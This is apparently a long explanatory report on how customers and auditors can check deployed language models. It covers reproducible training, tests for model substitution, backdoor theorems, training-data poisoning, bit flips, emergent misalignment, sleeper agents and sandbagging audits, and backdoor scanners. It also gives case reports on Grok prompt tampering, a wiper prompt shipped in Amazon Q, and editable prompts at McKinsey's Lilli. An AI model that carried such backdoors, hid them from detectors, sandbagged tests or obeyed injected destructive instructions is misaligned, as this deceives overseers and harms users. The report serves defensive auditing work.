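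Some experts think people exaggerate the difficulty of reproducing a model exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards reproducibility as a set of well-understood engineering problems, and an earlier project that reproduced seven models exactly. The paper acknowledges that results generally do not match exactly across different chip types or software versions, and that the cost of retraining makes large language models especially hard to reproduce. Exact reproduction is possible, but it requires funding and planning from the start.

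Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did so for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum and calculated each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that every chip would get the same number. Training took about four weeks on six machines and ran roughly five times slower than with ordinary software. Because of this, they used less training data, and the model scores lower than a comparable one. They also published the data, the code and a hash for each training step, so anyone can replay a step on a home computer and compare the hash.

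No single volunteer can replay the whole run, so the strength of the audit depends on how many steps people check together. If one step in a run of 100,000 is dishonest, auditors who replay 1,000 steps at random have a 1% chance of finding it. If they replay every step, they establish that the developer used the published data and recipe. Replaying the steps would not reveal a harmful document in the published data, but the auditors could then search the data for one.

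*Hawkeye* (2026) addresses part of the problem with less overhead. Its method imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor instead of changing how the GPU calculates. In tests, it exactly reproduced every multiplication of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, provided the checker knew which type of GPU had done the original calculation. Training also involves other operations, so the method can so far serve only as part of an audit.

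### Checking which model a service is running

The developer runs the model on its own servers, so Brackwell sees only text and has no file to hash or training run to replay.

Comparing individual answers is not enough, because a model normally chooses among likely tokens at random. Even with the same weights and seed, the answer can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on one model in which the number of simultaneous requests and the hardware changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. If the provider records these conditions, a checker with a copy of the weights can sometimes re-run a request and check that the result is identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that some changes in the number of simultaneous requests leave the output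 scores exactly the same, while others alter them. Most customers have neither the records nor the weights, so they have to compare large numbers of answers statistically.

Gao and colleagues gave this problem its standard form. The checker collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, using the same prompts, and tests whether both could have come from the same model. To measure how similar two answers are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

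distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. The checker compares this with the distances that arise by chance between two sets of answers from the trusted copy, and raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of those are at least as large.

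With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than if the provider had substituted another model. The test does not identify the cause, which could be deliberate compression or a mistake in the provider's software.

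A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem for tests that rely on unusual prompts, and proposes a test that needs only one answer from the service per prompt. The checker generates many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In the paper's experiments, this test detected a 4-bit compressed substitute more reliably than the type of test used by Gao and colleagues, with the same number of requests.

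Providers can also mix models, answering most requests with the advertised one and the rest with a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this practice in relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its method looks for a mismatch, then tries to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the answers.

Honest differences in settings make mixing harder to detect. A provider might add its own default system prompt or use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Either can shift the answers as a change of weights would. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for this. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the approved model:

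score = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The test then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch balance around zero, because a legitimate setting tends to shift all the answers together. If the model has been substituted, individual answers still look odd after this adjustment. The checker counts the scores above 3 and compares the total with the count from legitimate configurations.

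On 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In simulations that replaced a tenth of the answers, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. When the company adapted the two earlier tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, they also detected nothing. The company was comparing its own method with its own adaptations, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it does show that making a test tolerate more honest variation also makes it miss more dishonest variation.

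The checker also has to decide what counts as the approved model. Gao and colleagues treat a compressed model as a departure from the original weights, whereas *API-TAIL* accepts some lower-precision versions as legitimate. A contract that only names the model does not establish whether such versions count as approved.

Brackwell cannot get a trusted copy of a model that the developer keeps private. It can instead save several hundred answers on the day it approves the model and compare later answers with those, an option that Gao and colleagues also suggest. It should use the same system prompt and settings each time. The comparison could reveal that the developer has replaced or retrained the model, but it would probably miss a change that affects very few requests.

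### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

A backdoor is an extreme case of a change that affects few requests, because it takes effect only when a particular trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions no practical test can find one. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest outside company to train a classifier, a model that here answers yes or no to each loan application. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by making a tiny change to the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm, which is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem, can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

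The paper contains two results. The first covers any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The company adds a program that reads part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the program reverses the decision. To find even one such application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction does not try to hide the added program, so a bank that could inspect the weights might notice it, but the bank still could not work out which applications trigger it.

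The other result holds even if the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random numbers that training never adjusts. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only by drawing those numbers with a hidden regularity. Detecting that regularity would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. An auditor who checked the data and the arithmetic but not how the random numbers were drawn would therefore find nothing wrong. Donaghy and colleagues' method gives the company less opportunity to cheat this way, because a public formula calculates every random number from the seed.

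Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is a reasonable lesson for a customer in Brackwell's position, who can only send requests, because no number of passed tests can rule out a backdoor hidden by a capable and dishonest developer. It does not follow that present language models contain such backdoors, or that inspecting their weights is futile. Language models have many layers, and developers train all of them. The paper calls its result for fully visible weights a proof of concept, and leaves open whether that kind of backdoor would survive further training. It does prove that the signature kind can be made to survive, by showing that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that the usual training method no longer changes the network.

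Later work has both extended and weakened the result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in one of the 2022 constructions for visible weights, someone without the key can find manipulated inputs more effectively than the key's owner. Their own construction avoids this flaw and works for networks with many layers, but the first layer must still consist of random numbers that training does not change. It also gives the key's owner a different power, which is to find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Other researchers have designed a version for language models that relies on scrambling programs so that nobody can understand them. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that version far from practical, partly because models without a backdoor would need to contain scrambled programs too.

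An intruder is more likely to plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data, but this method also has limits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the model can learn the trigger rule, which determines when it misbehaves, only from the labels of training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

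Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than guessing. The result assumes the defender has the weights and a representative set of triggering inputs. Finding those inputs is usually the hard part, so an ordinary backdoor may still go unnoticed for a long time.

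*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. The guarantees depend on the task's correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure. A refund conversation has many acceptable replies and no obvious structure of that kind, so it is hard to see how Brackwell could use these guarantees.

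## Experiments on small changes to model weights

Researchers deliberately modify test models to study how small a change is enough to alter a real language model, and how often an auditor would find it. The theorem on undetectable backdoors does not settle either question. Because the researchers make the changes themselves, they know what there is to find. They have fine-tuned models on one narrow subject, inserted documents into training data and flipped single bits in a computer's memory.

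### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning language models on insecure computer code also made them behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Models in matched control groups did not show this behaviour, as Rao, Gong and colleagues recount in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

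The update to a model's weights can be very small. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on bad financial advice. In one version, the update had rank 1, so it consisted of a single column and a single row of numbers. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another AI model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training on the bad advice began.

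The same models showed no strong effect when tested with a standard set of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly makes a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, so a company that tests a new version only with harmful requests could easily miss it.

Estimates of how common the effect is vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material on 168 prompts from outside the training subject, with eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%, though about ten times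 the rate before fine-tuning.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how misalignment is measured. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use the same small set of questions, and that the measured rate depends on those questions, the AI judge and the cut-off scores. A model that has simply become less capable can also look misaligned. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A figure such as 27% therefore describes one model on one test, and a developer can't use it to predict what another update will do.

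Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how its answers would score for misalignment afterwards. If this holds more widely, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test most heavily after an update.

Misalignment looks easier to prevent than to predict. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases the researchers could prevent misalignment by stopping training early, while keeping over 90% of task performance. This requires testing intermediate versions of a model as well as the final one.

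Repairing a model after it has become misaligned is less certain to work. Rao and colleagues at first seemed to repair their model with only 40 examples of good advice, and training on more bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and training on bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

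A repair can also hide the misbehaviour it fails to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but some of what remained now appeared only in particular contexts, including some harmless ones. A model in that state could pass the tests that had exposed the original problem, and its developer would have accidentally created something like a backdoor.

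### A few hundred documents in the training data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish or edit web pages may be able to poison this collection by adding documents that teach the model an unwanted behaviour. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, the attack gets harder as datasets grow, because the attacker has to add more documents.

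Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model barely changes with the model's size. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make each model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the writing was noticeably worse.

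Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, and the increase exceeded 200. Poisoning with 100 documents did not succeed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. If all the training documents were that length, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250.

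Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or slightly different, and their scores on ordinary ability tests hardly changed, so routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

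The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe and helpful assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Both behaviours are also simple, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. The study is good evidence that the share of poisoned text is the wrong thing to measure, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial model.

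### Faults that flip a single bit

While a model runs, its weights sit in the computer's memory as bits (ones and zeros), and a hardware fault can flip a bit from one value to the other. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains that the effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in a common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, which is too little to matter. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

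An accidental fault of the last kind would probably produce obvious nonsense. The greater worry for oversight is an attacker who picks a bit that changes the model's behaviour without breaking it. *SBFA* (2025) presents a stealthy method for compromising a language model by flipping a single bit, and reports that it works on both full-precision and compressed weights.

Many such results come from simulations, in which researchers change exactly the bit they want. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates these from physical demonstrations, in which the attacker has to make real memory fail in the right place. It lists the single-flip collapse of a language model's accuracy among the simulations. It also cites a physical attack on the weights of a safety-trained language model, which made the model comply with requests it should refuse but needed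 several flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes triggering single-bit faults in real hardware too, so single-flip results may no longer be limited to simulations.

A signature on the model file does not protect against this fault, which changes the copy in memory but not the file on disk. The file would still pass a check before loading, so an operator would have to recheck the weights while the model is running to detect the change. Reloading the signed file would remove the fault but also destroy the evidence of what had happened.

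### Backdoors and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the starting point for much later work, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code under one condition and flawed code under another, the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and none of three kinds of safety training reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour, sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find.

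The experiment showed that developers cannot rely on further training to remove backdoors from a model. It did not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves, and it did not estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied how backdoors work inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when a trigger appeared. The study used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns. Some patterns distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other patterns suppressed the switch. An auditor who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger may therefore still not know how to disable the backdoor.

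### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes this kind of search as feasible but labour-intensive. AI agents can do some of this work, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites agents that uncovered a deliberately planted goal on their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the format to models that deliberately perform below their ability in tests.

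The organisers of a game know the right answer and can score the teams against it, which nobody can do in an audit of a commercial model. But a team in a game keeps looking because it has good reason to expect that there is something to find, while an auditor of a commercial model has no such reason and has to decide when to stop. A game with a single altered model also can't measure false alarms, because the organisers would have to include unaltered models without telling the teams which ones they were.

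### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with both the old and new versions of a model can look for what changed. Minder and colleagues did this with activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the original and fine-tuned models, averaged the difference in activations over the opening tokens, and translated this average into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the web texts were not about finance. When the researchers amplified the difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

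Tests of the method used 33 models, built from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and others gave bad advice, concealed a secret word or expressed a fondness for cats. An AI agent had to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the comparison results and five prompts to each version, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. The best agent without the comparison results did so in 39%, though it could send 50 prompts. The first agent gave a largely accurate description of the details for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

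Minder and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples too closely. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included unrelated text, although some models then learned the intended material less well. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

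The method therefore suits an update like Brackwell's refund training, where all the examples concern one subject. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of words would probably leave a much fainter trace. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate to set beside the 91%, because the agent's task was to say what each model had learned, and all 33 had learned something unusual.

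### Scanners for backdoors

Often there is no trusted earlier version to compare with, for example when a company downloads a model from a public collection. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner can get a model to repeat some of them. A trigger also leaves signs in a model's internal activity and makes its output more predictable. The scanner ranks phrases that recur in the repeated text by these signs, then tests the most suspicious ones to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

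The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply when triggered, the scanner caught 36, or 88%. It also caught 5 of the 6 models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the scanner either did not pick out the trigger from the repeated text or ranked the trigger too low.

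Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detection methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the models with fixed replies:

| Original model | Backdoored models tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish within 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

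Microsoft's scanner did best throughout, but its developers ran the comparison and made nearly all of the backdoored models. BAIT's percentages do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, but they would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its totals may include one extra model in each group.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a public collection have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 100 clean models. Someone would then have to investigate more than 100 models to confirm the 9.

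Part of a trigger was often enough to activate one of these backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. This helps defenders, because a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a model to respond to a narrower range of triggers.

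Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, such as hidden markers that identify a model's origin. The scanner's reliance on memorised examples may also be a weak point, since Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples.

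Their own detector does not depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The imitation cannot learn a behaviour that ordinary prompts never set off, so if the two models still differ sharply on some prompts, the suspect model may have a hidden behaviour. The detector then ranks groups of prompts by the size of the difference, so a person can read the top of the list and guess the trigger.

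In all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, the difference for prompts containing the trigger was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. But an auditor does not know the trigger and has to rely on related prompts, which gave weaker signals. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers among the 518 they tested. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there may be no related prompts to find.

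The detector does not produce a verdict, so it has no simple false-positive rate. The researchers set their threshold at the top 5% of harmless results. By that standard, about 26 of the 518 groups would stand out even in a clean model, and an auditor would have to judge whether they meant anything.

Very few studies test a detector against someone who is trying to defeat it. Haselhorst and colleagues did so with one of their backdoors, by training the backdoored model to resemble the clean one internally. At least for this backdoor, hiding made the attack less reliable. It had worked every time, but after the training it worked only 13% to 48% of the time. The backdoor also became harder to detect. The group of prompts that pointed to it fell from first of 518 in the detector's ranking to between 9th and 86th, which left the auditor with much more to read.

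Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than behaviour that a model picks up by accident. Haselhorst and colleagues say this may be true of their own test models, which gave many of their clearest results. Their signal was much weaker for two Chinese models that may avoid politically sensitive topics, where nobody knows whether the developers intended the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier problem, because they knew the unwanted action and only had to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but still failed in more realistic settings.

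### Access to weights and the size of test models

All these detection methods need more access than most customers have. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models available only through a provider's service. The method from Minder and colleagues requires the weights of both versions, and the one from Haselhorst and colleagues requires the suspect model's weights and a clean public model to train.

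Brackwell sees only the model's replies, so its position is closest to that of the agents without comparison results, which recognised the purpose of at most 39% of the narrowly trained models. Even those agents could question the original model alongside the altered one. Brackwell can do this only while the developer keeps the old version in service. To use the stronger methods, it would have to rely on the developer, or on a reviewer the developer gives the weights to.

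Even with access to the weights, it is unclear how well the methods work on the largest models. The models in these detection tests had at most 32 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested none above 9 billion. Yet in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, emergent misalignment appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

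## Case reports of changed prompts, settings and models in deployed products

When a deployed AI product starts to behave oddly, the public has to rely on the company's account, press reports and whatever users happened to notice. For eight cases from 2025 and early 2026, these sources are detailed enough to trace at least some of the weaknesses involved. In three of them, someone changed an AI product without approval, and in a fourth an outsider could have done so. In the other four, people with the right access made a change that went wrong, so a ban on unapproved changes would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

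### Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He also said that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it.

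A former xAI engineer, quoted in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. But Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. If so, the change passed through an existing review step, and requiring review would not have been enough to stop it. A reviewer used to checking code may pay little attention to one added sentence of English. xAI has not explained what the reviewers saw, and the published accounts do not establish how long the line was in the prompt.

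Users caught the change because xAI let them read the prompt. They were in effect providing oversight, but this works only when someone happens to read the prompt.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's prompt on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. X users were again the first to notice, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

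xAI called the change to Grok unauthorised and said someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had reversed the change by the evening of 15 May.

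The May incident seems to have required two weaknesses. Someone could change the live prompt without review, and apparently no program compared the live prompt with the last approved version. Such a comparison takes little computation, because a prompt is a short text that can be hashed, and it could have raised an alarm within minutes.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It did not identify the person or explain how they had avoided the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Two months later, US lawmakers were still asking xAI which checks it had introduced, in a letter published as Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task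 Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

### The altered release of Amazon Q

The suspect at xAI was apparently an insider. In July 2025 an outsider got instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the main account of the incident. The service that built the extension held a credential with more access than it needed. An intruder used this credential to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running.

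A related bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how an outsider could get such a credential. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, and the build service would automatically run proposals from people it had no reason to trust, in an environment that also held the credential. AWS notes that this led to unapproved changes only where the credential's permissions and the controls on the repository were also too loose. The chain therefore had at least three links:

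- The build service ran strangers' code close to a credential.
- The credential allowed its holder to change the product.
- New code could go from the repository into a release without a person stopping it.

Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would probably have prevented this release. Brackwell's shared build credential is a similar weakness. Amazon itself released the altered version, so a customer who checked only where the package came from would have found nothing wrong.

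The hacker told reporters that they had made their proposal on 13 July and that the altered version came out on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). They also claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning. AWS found a syntax error in the code, which fits that claim but does not prove it. In either case, customers were protected at the end only by a defect in the intruder's code, and companies cannot rely on that as a safeguard.

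On 23 July AWS wrote that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification", but by 25 July it stated in its bulletin that malicious code had gone out with the extension. By then AWS had withdrawn version 1.84.0, replaced the credential and released a clean version. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but AWS did not say in the bulletin how many received the altered version.

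Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, doubted that the company could know that no customer had lost anything, because any trace of deletions would be on customers' own machines. The Stack quotes his argument in *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*. AWS based its conclusion on the code, which is sound reasoning if the error stopped the code on every machine. But The Stack reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines, though without success. AWS could have settled the point by publishing its test of the altered version.

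Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, asked AWS other questions in the same article: when the intruder took the credential, how many repositories it gave access to, how long they had been exposed, and how AWS had found the misuse. The answers would show whether this was the only change the intruder made.

### Write access to McKinsey's Lilli platform

Lilli is the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, aimed its AI agent at the platform without giving the agent a password. CodeWall claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that the agent could read and change the entire live database within two hours. It blames familiar software weaknesses, saying that some parts of the platform required no login and that one of these parts did not handle incoming data safely. The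 platform had been running for more than two years, and McKinsey's own scanners had not found the problem.

CodeWall's most important claim for oversight is that the database held Lilli's system prompts, which an intruder could have rewritten without releasing any new code. It does not claim to have changed any of them. It also reports finding 95 configurations for 12 types of model. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes these as 95 system prompts in the database, but CodeWall lists them among finds "beyond the database", so the figure does not establish how many prompts an intruder could have edited.

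In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement is about client data and does not confirm or deny the claim about prompts.

CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the article before publication. If so, they had a chance to object to the passage on prompts, which makes it more believable. Still, the evidence comes from a company advertising its product. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo), the co-founder of another security company fairly concludes that the public record supports the general shape of the incident but not every step or number. The claim that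 the prompts were in the writable database is therefore plausible, though nobody independent has confirmed it.

Databases can record every change to a row, so CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong. It is not known whether McKinsey's database kept such a record. If it did not, the investigators would have struggled to rule out that someone had altered a prompt and later restored it.

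D'Angelo concludes more generally that when a company stores prompts, routing rules and similar settings as ordinary editable data, anyone who can write to the database can change what the model does without going through code review. Brackwell's settings service has the same gap.

### Outdated instructions in Grok

Grok's third incident began on 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, when xAI made an ordinary update to code that the bot on X depended on. The update unexpectedly brought back instructions that the company had abandoned but not deleted. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

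Neither weakness would have caused this alone, because the old instructions were harmless while no program used them and the update would have been harmless without them. A reviewer who looked only at the changed lines of code might have missed the instructions, which were already there.

xAI said that it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so Grok went on posting for at least three hours after the company knew. The published accounts do not explain the delay. The staff may have needed someone with authority to switch off a popular product, or they may have hoped to repair it while it ran.

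To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time and observe what changes. xAI blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. A reviewer might well approve any one of these, but together they could lead a bot to answer a hateful post in kind. xAI did not publish separate results for each instruction, so it is unclear whether the harm required all three.

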